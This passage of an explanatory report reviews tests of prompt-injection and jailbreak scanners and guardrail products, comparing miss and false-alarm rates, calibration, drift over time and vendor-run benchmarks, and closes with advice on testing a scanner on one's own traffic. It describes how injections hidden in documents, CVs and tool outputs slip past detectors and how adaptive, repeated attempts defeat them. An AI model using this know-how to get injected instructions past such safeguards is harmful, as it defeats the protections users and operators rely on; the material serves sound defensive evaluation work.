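| Jailbreaks (396) | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Scams and misinformation inserted in documents (60) | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| Instructions in documents that change the model's behaviour (150) | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |
| **Harmless texts flagged** | | | |
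| deepset prompts (399) | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Prompts from the jailbreak dataset (398) | 1.3% | 16.6% | 19.6% |
| Documents (778) | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% |
| NotInject (339) | 46.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% |

Miss rates ranged from 1% to 97%, but they weren't always higher on new data. All three scanners did far better on jailbreaks than on the dataset Biswas used to set the thresholds, so much of the range reflects which attacks the scanners were built to catch. The false-positive rate more clearly failed to carry over. Biswas chose the thresholds to hold it at 1%, but ProtectAI's classifier flagged 40% of the harmless documents at its threshold.

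The thresholds are also uncertain. One per cent of 399 prompts is about four, so each threshold depends on a few high-scoring prompts. Biswas's margins of error account for the choice of attacks but not the choice of these prompts.

Setting a new threshold for each kind of data did not solve the problem when Biswas tried it. With thresholds chosen to flag 1% of the harmless documents, the three scanners missed between 96% and 100% of the instructions that change a model's behaviour, because these thresholds were higher than the scores of nearly all the attacks. ProtectAI's classifier had an AUC of only 0.42 on this data, which means that harmless documents tended to score higher than attacks.

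A language model acting as a judge failed differently. With a threshold set on the deepset prompts, it missed 80.5% of the same attacks, but its AUC was 0.91 and it flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but also raise some extra false alarms, though Biswas doesn't report how many.

To find out why the small classifiers failed on documents, Biswas tested them on the same instructions alone and inside host documents. ProtectAI's classifier gave instructions without harmful content an average score of 0.52 on their own and 0.07 inside a document. Both versions of Prompt Guard 2 scored them below 0.05 either way. Testing only on bare instructions would therefore overstate how well ProtectAI's classifier detects instructions inside documents.

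The 512-token cut-off discussed earlier may explain some of the missed attacks in documents. Biswas reports that no indirect input was longer than 206 tokens, which would rule this out, but his length check may have measured the instructions without their documents. It covers 250 texts with a median of 19 tokens, while the test had 210 attacks in emails and tables.

### Confident misses and calibration error

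Biswas's main interest was in how confident the scanners were when they missed an attack. For the set $M$ of missed attacks, with scores $p_i$, he defines severity as

$$S = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M}(1-p_i)$$

A severity of 1 means that every missed attack had a score of zero. In all his tests with at least ten misses, severity was between 0.99 and 1.00. The low thresholds guarantee a severity of at least 0.97, but the missed attacks usually scored well below the threshold, with averages of about 0.001 to 0.007.

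A common measure of whether scores are trustworthy, the expected calibration error, can hide this. To calculate it, a tester sorts all $N$ texts into bins by score. In each bin $b$, with $n_b$ texts, the tester compares the average score, $\text{conf}_b$, with the share of texts that really are attacks, $\text{acc}_b$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b\right|$$

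A scanner that gives every text a score of zero catches no attacks, but it can still appear well calibrated. All the texts go into one bin with an average score of zero, so the calibration error equals the share of texts that are attacks. The error would be 0.07 on a test with 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, and 0.001 if one text in a thousand were an attack. More generally, Biswas shows that $m$ confidently missed attacks in a test of $N$ texts can add at most $m/N$ to the error, so their effect shrinks as harmless texts are added.

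His clearest real example is the larger Prompt Guard 2, tested on scams and misinformation in documents. Its calibration error was 0.06 on all the texts but 0.91 on the attacks alone, and he calls it severely miscalibrated on attacks. But the 0.91 is one minus the average score the scanner gave an attack, and it doesn't show whether the scanner caught them. Prompt Guard 2 caught 78% of the attacks in this test because its threshold was only 0.004. Low scores cause problems when someone reads them as probabilities or uses a standard threshold of 0.5. The miss rate is still the better measure of how many attacks get through.

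In Biswas's test on two Qwen models, described earlier, the injections that the scanners missed succeeded about as often as the ones they caught. Of the injections that succeeded against a model, ProtectAI's classifier had missed 64% to 68%, the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 had missed 53% to 60%, and the smaller version had missed nearly all. Of all the injections in the test, about a quarter got past ProtectAI's classifier and succeeded, and about 40% got past the smaller Prompt Guard 2 and succeeded.

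### A different best scanner on each test

A team training its own scanner may not be able to rely on a benchmark to choose the type. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* compares several types trained on 694 prompts from three public datasets and tested on other prompts from those datasets and on three sets of new data. The researchers chose each threshold on validation data from the original datasets and repeated the training on three different splits. The table gives the average macro-F1.

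| Scanner | Original datasets | HarmBench attacks, Alpaca prompts | New injections, NotInject prompts | Qualifire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.60 | 0.50 | **0.81** | 0.67 |
| Word counts and flags for attack phrases | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Sentence meaning and written rules | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.65 | **0.73** |
| RoBERTa | **0.95** | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| DeBERTa | 0.93 | **0.75** | 0.73 | 0.64 |

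The neural encoders RoBERTa and DeBERTa scored far higher than the others on the original datasets, but their scores fell by 0.18 to 0.32 on new data. Fomin's experiment covered only probes, so this is evidence that fine-tuned encoders have the same problem. However, these encoders were trained on only 694 prompts, and training on more varied data might reduce the drop.

Surprisingly, simple word counts did best on the third test. Its harmless prompts come from NotInject and contain words typical of attacks, which should make the test hard for a scanner that only counts words. The researchers think the attacks in this test contain telltale words, and that the result reflects the dataset rather than an ability to generalise. The test also takes all its attacks from one source and all its harmless prompts from another, so scanners could use differences in style to tell them apart. The HarmBench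 and Alpaca test has the same weakness. Qualifire supplies both kinds of text itself, and no scanner scored above 0.73 on it.

Adding flags for typical attack phrases improved the word-count scanner on the original datasets but lowered its score on the third test from 0.81 to 0.62. A developer who looked only at the original datasets would have kept the flags.

The word-count scanner's much better apparent performance on this new data than on the original datasets is probably due mostly to the threshold and the mix of texts. Its AUC was similar on both, at 0.90 and 0.92. Which scanner did best on the third test also depends on the measure. At a 1% false-positive rate, DeBERTa caught 35% of the attacks and the word-count scanner caught 23%, but DeBERTa's result varied so much between the three runs that its lead is uncertain.

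LLM Guard's injection scanner, a finished product that the researchers tested without retraining, was no more consistent. It scored 0.72 on Qualifire, almost as high as the best of their own scanners, but only 0.45 on the third test, where it caught none of the attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

### Miss rates over nine months

Attacks also change over time, so a scanner can become less accurate without anyone changing it. Piet and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023 and fine-tuned a small Llama model on the first month's data. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

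The researchers then retrained the scanner every week on its own decisions. Each week, the current scanner labelled the new prompts, and they added these to the training data as if the labels were correct. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the scanner trained only on the first month caught 95.8% of the jailbreaks over the whole period, while the one retrained weekly caught 99.7%. Retraining with correct human labels gave the same 99.7%.

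Retraining a scanner on its own labels works only if attacks change slowly. A scanner trained on last month's jailbreaks has to recognise most of this month's. If it labels a new kind of attack as harmless, retraining on that label makes it more likely to keep missing that attack. Piet and colleagues built a second system that detects jailbreaks by their effect. When a model gives a harmful answer, the system takes the suspected jailbreak from the prompt, combines it with ten other harmful requests, and checks whether the model answers those as well. This system missed 4.1% of jailbreaks at a 1% false-positive rate, more than the retrained scanner did, but it found some new kinds that the scanner had missed.

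The dates in this dataset are partly simulated. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from 76 templates on a website where people shared and voted on them. The researchers combined these templates with different harmful requests and used changes in votes to estimate how often people used each template on a given day. They also assumed that attackers didn't know about the scanner or try to evade it. If attackers do adapt, the miss rate could rise much faster.

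A scanner could also separate the jailbreaks in this dataset from the harmless prompts by differences in style between their sources. Almost all the jailbreaks come from websites and forums where people share prompts, while the harmless prompts come from a collection of real chats. This might help explain the very low miss rate at the start, but the later rise is harder to explain this way because the sources stayed the same. The study is good evidence that a fixed scanner can get worse within months, but the rate of decline it measured shouldn't be applied to other attacks or to current models.

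### When a left-out dataset is unlike real traffic

Leave-one-dataset-out testing can underestimate or overestimate how well a classifier will perform in a real application, as Fomin acknowledges. The left-out dataset is new to the classifier, but it may not resemble the application's traffic.

Testing on a dataset excluded from training is too harsh for a team that can train on its own data. The probe flagged 17.4% of Enron's emails when it was trained without any of them, but its accuracy on Enron was 99.2% when the training data included other Enron emails. A company that builds an email assistant can collect harmless emails from its own staff and train on them. If its future emails resemble those, the second result may better indicate how often to expect false alarms. The company would still need to test attack detection on datasets excluded from training, since it can't collect future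 attacks in advance.

The fixed threshold of 0.5 also makes the results in the large table look somewhat worse. Across all the left-out datasets combined, a threshold of 0.01 gave the best F1, 0.85 compared with 0.79 at 0.5. But Fomin found this threshold using the test labels, and the best value for individual datasets ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, so a team could not have known which threshold to choose.

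The test overestimates performance on new data when the remaining datasets resemble the one left out. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, so when one is left out, the classifier can still learn from the other. When Fomin left out both at once, accuracy on them fell from 71% to 45%. Some harmless prompts are also copied across datasets, so leaving out one dataset keeps some of its texts in the training data, and the false-positive rates on those datasets may be too low.

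But training on related datasets doesn't always improve accuracy. When Fomin left all three datasets of indirect injections out of training, accuracy on LLMail was about ten points higher than when he left out only LLMail. Training on the other two had apparently made the probe worse at recognising LLMail's attacks.

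## What independent tests of guardrail products have found

A company that buys a guardrail product usually can't retrain it or inspect its training data, so it depends on tests run by others. Academics, non-profit researchers and consultancies run some of these tests, but many come from firms that sell guardrails or security testing themselves. It helps to know who ran a test, but the data and settings can change a product's score just as much, even when the tester has nothing to sell.

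### Which products outsiders could test

In August 2024, two researchers at the University of Edinburgh searched for tools that filter what enters or leaves an LLM. Their paper, *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (Palit and Woods, 2025), lists 13 tools, nine proprietary and four open source, none of which is the researchers' own. They asked the proprietary providers for a trial or limited access, but only four of the nine offered free trials, and some never replied. Some proprietary products, including Azure Prompt Shield, had so little technical documentation that the researchers worked out their features from press releases.

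Palit and Woods tested all four open-source tools (LLM Guard, Rebuff, Vigil and LangKit) and three proprietary ones (Lakera Guard, Calypso AI Moderator and Azure Prompt Shield). The paper's text mentions four proprietary tools, but the results cover three. Providers that expect a bad result have a good reason not to take part, so the six missing proprietary products may not perform like the three tested. They suggest that a body with more influence over the industry, such as MITRE, could get more providers to take part.

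### The Palit benchmark

The researchers wrote or generated 500 prompts for four imagined applications: a translator, a personal finance assistant, a tool that turns questions into database queries, and a general chatbot. Of these, 379 are attacks and 121 are harmless, and 30 of the harmless ones imitate the form of an attack. The researchers ran each tool on the prompts alone, then on the prompts with the application's system prompt in front, and finally on deepset's public dataset of 263 attacks and 399 harmless prompts. They also asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to judge every prompt, as a baseline. Each table cell gives the share of attacks caught, then the share of harmless prompts flagged.

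| Tool | Prompt alone | With system prompt | deepset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo as a judge | 94%, 44% | 99%, 86% | 95%, 43% |
| Rebuff | 84%, 68% | timed out | 76%, 29% |
| LLM Guard | 60%, 12% | 56%, 36% | 41%, 1% |
| Vigil | 52%, 9% | 42%, 4% | 45%, 1% |
| Lakera Guard | 50%, 6% | 71%, 14% | 71%, 0.7% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 36%, 7% | 48%, 7% | 39%, 0% |
| Calypso AI Moderator | 30%, 8% | 32%, 10% | 44%, 7% |
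| LangKit, similarity check | 22%, 10% | 45%, 15% | 54%, 19% |

Palit and Woods rate Lakera Guard and LLM Guard as the best overall. Lakera Guard took 0.07 seconds per prompt, while Rebuff took 29 seconds, or several minutes when the system prompt was included. But Lakera Guard missed half the attacks when it received the prompts alone. It also wrongly flagged seven harmless prompts, a false-positive rate of 6%. Because that count is so small, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 12%.

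Adding the system prompt to the text being scanned tripled LLM Guard's false positives. The developer's system prompt is full of instructions, so a scanner that reads it with a harmless question may well flag the combination. Lakera Guard caught 21 percentage points more attacks with the system prompt, but its false-positive rate more than doubled. Without a comparison at the same false-positive rate, it is unclear whether Lakera Guard became better at telling attacks from harmless prompts. Buyers therefore need to know which text the testers sent to the product.

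The paper reports that all the tools detected more on the deepset data, possibly because its attacks are simpler or because the developers trained their tools on it. But the paper's table shows that LLM Guard and Vigil caught a smaller share of attacks on deepset than on the prompts alone. Their accuracy rose because 60% of the deepset prompts are harmless and they flagged very few of those.

The ranking also depends on which program generated the attacks. On the prompts alone, Lakera Guard, which the researchers ranked first, caught 78% of the attacks from a generator called HouYi, more than any other product. It caught 58% of the attacks from garak, fewer than LLM Guard, Rebuff, Vigil and Calypso AI Moderator did, and only 14% of those from a third generator, PromptMap.

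The results for handwritten attacks are less reliable. According to one table, GPT-3.5 Turbo stopped none of them when the system prompt was included. Palit and Woods cite this as a reason why applications need separate security tools. The percentages imply that 81 of the 379 attacks were handwritten, so missing all of them would limit recall to 79%. But another table lists recall as 98.9%, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

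### Harmless requests that look like jailbreaks

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) is a larger and more recent test, covering 33 systems from 17 developers. It compared specialised guardrails with general language models acting as judges. None of the authors works for a guardrail vendor, and the UK's AI Security Institute gave the project a grant. The researchers ran the guardrails in their native input formats and gave all the general models the same prompt, which asked about harmful content.

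For the jailbreak test, the researchers put both harmful and harmless requests into the forms that jailbreaks take, such as role-play, and still counted the harmless ones as harmless. Lakera Guard, at its default setting, caught 95.3% of the attacks but flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests. The median false-positive rate was 50.4% for the dedicated detectors and 14.2% for the general models. GPT-5.4, one of the general models, caught 86.4% of the attacks and flagged 12.5% of the harmless requests.

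The 81.9% is not an estimate for ordinary traffic, because very few people phrase a harmless request, such as asking for a recipe, as a jailbreak. It is also debatable whether all of these flags are errors, since a company that wants to stop people from experimenting with jailbreaks might want them flagged whatever the request inside. One of the four jailbreak datasets is particularly weak evidence on false alarms because all its harmless prompts are variations on a single request. Prompt Guard 2's average false-positive rate exceeded 25% only because of that dataset.

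Two dedicated products did best on prompt injection. PIGuard caught 92.1% of attacks and flagged 0.3% of harmless prompts, while Lakera Guard caught 95.6% and flagged 14.4%. No general model caught more than 69.2%, but Waibl and colleagues acknowledge that asking these models about injections instead of harm might have narrowed the gap.

These figures are averages over two datasets, including the deepset collection. To average 95.6%, Lakera Guard must have caught at least 91% of the deepset attacks, compared with 71% in the Edinburgh test. Unless the two teams used quite different parts of the collection, the product or its settings must have changed between the tests. A vendor can update a product behind its interface at any time, so a test result should include the date as well as the product's name.

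PIGuard's 0.3% doesn't carry over to agents. *Passing the Test You Trained On* tested released scanners on clean tool outputs from AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated agent tasks. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of these outputs, enough to interrupt 60% of the tasks. ProtectAI's second classifier flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of the AgentDojo outputs and 66.9% of those from τ-bench, another agent benchmark. The flagged outputs contained no instructions, and a typical one just confirmed a password. Both sizes of Prompt Guard 2 flagged at most 0.6% of the outputs in either benchmark.

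A scanner's false-positive rate on ordinary text did not predict its rate on tool outputs. But scanners that flagged many outputs in one agent benchmark tended to flag many in the other. A team that builds agents should therefore look for a false-positive rate measured on tool outputs, which can be informative even if the tools differ from its own.

Test data can unintentionally favour a product. In an early run of BELLS-O's test for harmful content, a small Mistral model called Ministral 3B came first by a wide margin, catching about 97% of the harmful requests. An uncensored Mistral model had written some of those requests. After the researchers used another model to paraphrase the 380 synthetic requests, Ministral's score fell to 94%, while no other score changed much. They concluded that Ministral had been recognising the style of a related model.

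The benchmark's predecessor, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), was more critical. It judged none of five commercially deployed systems good enough for high-stakes use and recommended building scanners on strong general models. The 2026 results support that advice for jailbreaks but not for prompt injection or ordinary harmful requests. The specialised Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of harmful requests with no false alarms and took 0.19 seconds, while the general model gpt-oss-120b caught 93.5% with 0.3% false alarms and took 0.72 seconds.

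### A consultancy's test at default settings

*Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, an undated report by the consultancy Wavestone, compared nine products, each in its most default configuration. Three were from the cloud providers Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The prompts came from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Two thirds were legitimate, including some deliberately ambiguous ones, and one third were malicious.

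All three cloud products had F1 scores above 80%. Of the three, Azure Content Safety raised no false alarms, and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails blocked the most attacks. Guardrails AI and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails flagged every prompt, and LLM Guard flagged none.

Wavestone doesn't give false-positive rates in figures, but the mix of prompts limits what they could be. With two harmless prompts for every attack, a product with recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$ has

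$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1 + r + 2f}$$

A product that flags everything gets an F1 of 50% on this test, so a score above 80% is more impressive here than in a test that consists mostly of attacks. Azure Content Safety raised no false alarms, so it must have caught more than two thirds of the attacks to score above 80%. But a product that caught every attack could flag almost a quarter of the harmless prompts and still score above 80%. The three cloud products could therefore behave very differently in use despite their similar scores.

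The products that flagged everything or nothing probably weren't set up for the task. NeMo Guardrails is a library that developers have to configure, and LLM Guard is a collection of scanners they choose from. It caught 60% of the attacks in the Edinburgh test. The malicious prompts in Wavestone's data may have been mostly requests for harmful content, which an injection scanner is not trained to recognise. Testing products on their default settings treats them all alike, but it favours those that need no configuration.

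LLM Guard's injection scanner also did badly on the NotInject test in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, where it caught only 0.3% of the injections even at a false-positive rate of 5%. Depending on which of these three tests someone read, they could conclude that LLM Guard is among the best products available or that it does nothing.

In a second test, Wavestone used Promptfoo to generate attacks on the three cloud products, which blocked between 95% and 97% of them. Raising the sensitivity of the Amazon and Google products stopped more attacks but also blocked more harmless prompts. Even at their lowest settings, both blocked more than Azure Content Safety did. Wavestone concludes that companies should adapt guardrails to their own applications. This is sensible advice, but Wavestone could benefit from it, because companies hire consultancies to configure security products.

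### Products tested on a task they were not built for

Fomin's comparison of released classifiers shows how much a product's intended task matters. He tested the larger Prompt Guard 2, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, and the second versions of the ProtectAI and deepset classifiers. He used the datasets described earlier, in which the harmless texts are mostly ordinary prompts and business emails.

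| Share flagged | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 | ProtectAI v2 | deepset v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% | 0% | 99.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% | 73.6% | 96.6% |
| Indirect injections | 37.3% | 27.4% | 8.0% | over 99.9% |
| Attempts to extract a password | 100% | 15.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless texts | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.2% | 82.4% |

Meta trained Llama Guard to classify unsafe content, and it caught nearly all the harmful requests. It caught only 27% of the indirect injections, which is not surprising, because an instruction to forward an email contains nothing unsafe in that sense. ProtectAI's classifier is meant to detect injections. It caught none of the harmful requests, which is arguably the right result, because a plain request for something forbidden isn't an injection. But it caught only 8% of the indirect injections, which is a weakness. Prompt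 Guard 2 caught more of them than ProtectAI's classifier did, with far fewer false alarms, even though Meta had narrowed its scope to jailbreaks.

Deepset's classifier flagged so much harmless text that its high detection rates mean little. The paper's main text gives 99.8% as the classifier's overall detection rate, but in the detailed results that is the rate for harmful requests only.

The 100% scores for password extraction also call for some caution, because all of these attacks share the system prompt mentioned earlier. A classifier that reacted to that prompt alone would score 100%, but it would also block every innocent user of the application. The test could not reveal this because it included no harmless questions with the same system prompt.

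Fomin, who works for a security company, also compares these products with his own activation probe. For Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard, but not for the ProtectAI and deepset classifiers, he set the probe's threshold so that it flagged the same share of harmless text as the product it was compared with. At Llama Guard's false-positive rate of 3.0%, the probe caught 60.4% of the indirect injections, more than twice as many as Llama Guard. At Prompt Guard 2's rate of 0.4%, the probe caught 20.5% and Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3%. Fomin nevertheless claims in the paper's list of contributions that the probe leads both products on indirect injections at matched false-positive rates.

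In another respect, the comparison disadvantaged the probe, because Fomin always tested it on a dataset left out of its training, while the released products may have trained on some of the same public data.

### Tests by firms that sell guardrails

Staff at Beijing Caizhi Tech, which sells DKnownAI Guard, compared it with three rival products in *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). They drew 1,018 prompts from eight public collections of attacks and harmful requests, reviewed each by hand, and decided that a guardrail should block 852 and allow 166.

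| Product | Attacks caught, of 852 | Harmless prompts flagged, of 166 |
|---|---|---|
| DKnownAI Guard | 822 (96.5%) | 16 (9.6%) |
| Lakera Guard | 812 (95.3%) | 21 (12.7%) |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 743 (87.2%) | 17 (10.2%) |
| Azure Content Safety | 715 (83.9%) | 24 (14.5%) |

DKnownAI Guard comes first in both columns, but it beats Bedrock on false alarms by only one prompt and Lakera Guard on attacks caught by only ten out of 852. Labelling decisions could easily account for leads this small. Each of the 166 prompts counted as harmless came from a collection that had labelled it harmful, and the seller's own reviewers relabelled it. If those reviewers judge borderline cases the way the colleagues who built the product do, the labels will favour it even if nobody cheats. The test also contains no ordinary text, so it doesn't measure how often any of the four products would block a normal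 customer.

The seller also had to decide what counted as a block. For Azure, Li and colleagues counted any severity above zero in any category of harmful content, the strictest possible threshold, which tends to increase false alarms. For Lakera Guard, they counted only high-confidence results. Customers could choose other thresholds for both products. Li and colleagues published these rules and the raw counts, so readers can see how narrow the lead is.

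GuardionAI, another vendor, runs a leaderboard called *Agent Security Benchmark*, where its own product, ModernGuard, ranks first. The table compares F1 scores from this leaderboard with those from two of the other tests. The scores for the DKnownAI test are calculated from its published counts.

| | Wavestone | Li and colleagues | *Agent Security Benchmark* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | above 80% | 92% | 11% |
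| Azure | above 80% | 90% | 43% |
| Google Model Armor | above 80% | not tested | 19% |
| The tester's own product | none | 97% | 86% |

Part of the difference comes from the mix of prompts. In the DKnownAI test, a product that flagged everything would score 91%, so 90% and 92% are not impressive. The settings also differ. GuardionAI switched on only the filters for injections and jailbreaks, according to its description of the method, *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages*, while Li and colleagues also counted blocks by the filters for hate, violence and other harmful content. Either choice is defensible, but Bedrock's 92% and 11% are results for different parts of the product. A vendor that can choose among such settings can rank first without falsifying anything.

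Waibl and colleagues point out that Guardrails AI publishes an index of 24 systems in which its own products lead most categories. In Wavestone's test, Guardrails AI flagged every prompt.

Some vendors publish the results of attacks on their rivals' products but not on their own. Enkrypt AI announced in July 2025 that it had made 2,160 attempts to get past guardrails from Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and that each guardrail let at least some attacks through (Journal of Cyber Policy, *Enkrypt AI report reveals vulnerabilities in Azure, AWS, and Meta AI safety*, 2025). The download page for its report, *When Guardrails Bend*, advertises "critical security gaps" but doesn't give the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of harmless text that the products flagged.

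Enkrypt AI sells a guardrail, and its *AI Research* page lists several posts that compare that guardrail with competing products from Microsoft, Amazon and others. Its staff also published such a comparison in a paper. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) concludes that stronger security often makes an application less usable. If so, a count of successful attacks is incomplete without a false-positive rate.

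Lasso, which sells its own security product for LLMs, reports that AprielGuard, a released scanner, missed 42.2% of the attacks in its test and caught the other 883. Palit and Woods found no trial version of Lasso's product, so outsiders couldn't easily run the same attacks on it.

Firms that sell testing have a different interest, because customers have more reason to buy it when guardrails look worse. Mindgard has published research on weaknesses in six detectors and states that it informed all affected parties beforehand. It now sells a product for finding such weaknesses (Salivio, 2026, *Mindgard launches GuardBuster to test AI guardrails*). This doesn't make the research wrong, and a firm that specializes in attacking guardrails may well find faults that an academic with a public dataset would miss. But it has little commercial reason to test how well a product handles harmless text.

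### Test laboratories and public competitions

Two laboratories that specialise in testing security products such as antivirus software and firewalls have announced plans to test guardrails. NSS Labs (2026) announced its programme in March, with the company Keysight as lead partner, and said that nobody had yet validated these products independently through standardised tests. SecureIQLab planned to test up to 20 products from April 2026 and publish the results before the Black Hat security conference that summer. According to BriefGlance's *AI Firewall Security Validation Initiative to Disrupt Vendor Claims*, SecureIQLab pays for the tests itself and marks a product down if it blocks threats without reporting them. Most research tests ignore reporting, which security staff need to follow up attacks.

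Public competitions supply attacks written by people who were trying to win. Microsoft's LLMail-Inject challenge asked contestants to attack an email assistant at several levels of difficulty, and researchers now use the entries to test other scanners, including Fomin's probe and Munirathinam's written rules. The results don't show how either scanner would do in a competition, because the contestants adapted their attacks to the challenge's defences and not to the scanner being tested.

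### Attackers who learn from each result

A fixed test runs every product against the same set of texts, regardless of earlier results. In red-teaming, a person or program tries to break the defence and uses the result of each attempt to choose the next. A fixed test estimates what share of a certain collection of attacks a product would catch, while red-teaming is better for finding out whether a determined attacker can get through at all and how much effort it takes. Red-teaming results are hard to compare between products unless the attackers had similar skill, time and information about the defence.

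Hackett and colleagues (2025, described by Mindgard) and Nasr and colleagues (2025, summarised by Fomin) found that attackers who adapt to a defence can get past most of the detectors and other defences the researchers tested, including ones with good published results. Munirathinam saw the same effect on a small scale when he tested his own scanner. One of its detectors caught 19 of 20 attacks in a fixed test and none after he adapted the attacks.

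A ranking from a fixed test may not hold against such attackers either. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested leading models with single prompts and with conversations over several turns, and the two methods ranked the models differently. This is only indirect evidence about guardrails, because the paper tested models and not scanners. Conley and Chang also work for Cisco, which sells AI security. BELLS-O deliberately left out attacks that a program had optimised against a particular target, so its detection rates, including PIGuard's 92.1%, only cover attackers who don't adapt.

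Even without any learning, repeated attempts add up. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of getting through and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

At 95% recall, each attack has a 5% chance of getting past the scanner. An attacker then has a better than even chance of at least one success in 14 attempts, and a 92% chance in 50. This recall offers little protection if a single success is enough and the attacker can keep trying without penalty.

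It means little that some of Enkrypt AI's 2,160 attempts succeeded. By the same formula, the chance of at least one success would be 88% even if only one attempt in a thousand got through.

Real attempts are not independent, though, so the true figure can be higher or lower. Many scanners always give the same result for the same text, so sending one message 50 times counts as a single attempt with a 5% chance of success. Similar messages also often succeed or fail together. Attackers may also have different goals, some much harder than others. If each attempt works 10% of the time for half of the attackers and never works for the other half, the average is still 5% per attempt, but only about half of the attackers would succeed within 50 attempts, rather than 92%.

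An attacker who learns from earlier attempts is more likely to get through. Suppose an attacker makes ten attempts with a 5% chance of success each, works out from the results what the scanner lets through, and then makes ten more with a 20% chance each. The probability of at least one success in those 20 attempts is about 94%. Attackers can learn more from a product that returns a detailed score or names the rule that matched than from one that returns a general error message.

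The operator can also react. If the application suspends an account after five flagged messages, and each message has an independent 5% chance of passing, the attacker has only a 23% chance of getting one through before the suspension. This assumes the attacker can't open another account. Suspending accounts also requires a low false-positive rate, because an ordinary user whose work keeps triggering the scanner would lose their account too.

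## How a team can test a scanner on its own traffic

Published tests can narrow the choice of scanner, but a team still has to test the candidates on its own messages and documents. The test is fairer if the team settles its labels and threshold before seeing the results, because people who decide afterward tend to choose whatever makes the results look good.

### Channels, harms and harmless text

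The team starts by listing the channels through which text reaches or leaves the model. For the recruiting assistant, these are the recruiter's messages, the CVs, the tool results and the model's answers. For each channel, the team notes what harm an attack or a false alarm could do. A hidden line in a CV could raise a candidate's score, or leak other candidates' details if the assistant can send email. A false alarm on a CV could make an innocent candidate miss an interview, while one on a recruiter's message may only make the recruiter retype a question. The team can use these notes to draw up its coverage table and decide how many false alarms to accept on each channel.

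Next, the team collects a random sample of ordinary text from each channel over several weeks, in exactly the form the scanner will receive. Small changes to the input can greatly change the false-positive rate. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, removing the markup from GitHub project descriptions cut PIGuard's false-positive rate from 24.6% to 5.6%. Sheltron accepts a label for the source of a text, and changing it from "other" to "tool result" cut the scanner's false-positive rate on harmless τ-bench outputs from 85.6% to 4.4%. A tester who cleans up the text first or sets the wrong label will measure a different error rate from the one in the application.

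Random traffic isn't all harmless, though. If one request in a thousand is an attack, 10,000 requests contain about ten. A scanner with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag about nine attacks and ten harmless requests. Counting all 19 as false alarms would nearly double the measured rate. The team can correct this by reading only the flagged texts, because the few missed attacks among thousands of unflagged texts barely change the false-positive rate.

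If the application is an agent, the team can also produce text that it knows is harmless. *Passing the Test You Trained On* ran the correct tool calls for each benchmark task in an environment without attacks and recorded the outputs. A team can do the same with a test account whose data it wrote itself.

### Labelling

Before labelling anything, the team writes down what counts as an attack, with examples of hard cases, such as a security researcher's CV that quotes an injection or a cover letter that asks the reader for an interview. Two people then label the texts separately, without seeing the scanner's verdicts, and report how often they agree.

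The share of texts on which they agree can mislead when attacks are rare. Suppose each person marks ten of 1,000 texts as attacks, but they never pick the same one. They still agree on 980 texts, or 98%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each labeller uses each label. In this example, kappa is slightly below zero, so the labellers agreed no more often than expected by chance.

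Dingeto and Leeney (2026) made a similar check on the language model that judged whether attacks had worked in *AgentRedBench*, their benchmark of attacks on agents that use business software. A second model agreed with it on 92.1% of 178 attempts, with a kappa of 0.84. In 11 of the 14 disagreements, only the second model found harm. If the second model was always right, the main judge undercounted successful attacks by about 4.5 percentage points. A team should therefore report which way its labellers disagree as well as how often.

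Disputed texts should stay in the test under their own label, with results calculated both ways. They are often the hardest cases, so dropping them makes any scanner look better.

Correcting only the scanner's apparent errors has a similar effect. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş read eight of CASCADE's apparent false alarms. One was a request for software to hijack a vehicle's controls, which the dataset had labelled harmless. Fixing such labels is right, but labels may also be wrong where they match the scanner's result, so a fair check samples both matches and mismatches.

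### Attacks in the form in which they arrive

For each channel, the team puts attacks into the material that would carry them. To test a CV attack, it puts the attack in a PDF and runs the PDF through the application's own text extraction. PIGuard was trained on 53 of the 62 attack instructions in the InjecAgent collection, as short prompts. *Passing the Test You Trained On* placed the instructions in tool outputs instead. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with an instruction from its training data and 55.8% of those with a new one, so training on the wording didn't help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar.

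One planted attack may appear in several of an agent's tool outputs or in none. The same study therefore ran identical tool calls with and without the attack and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. Searching for the attack's text would have missed some cases, because the software changes the line breaks in long text when it formats an output.

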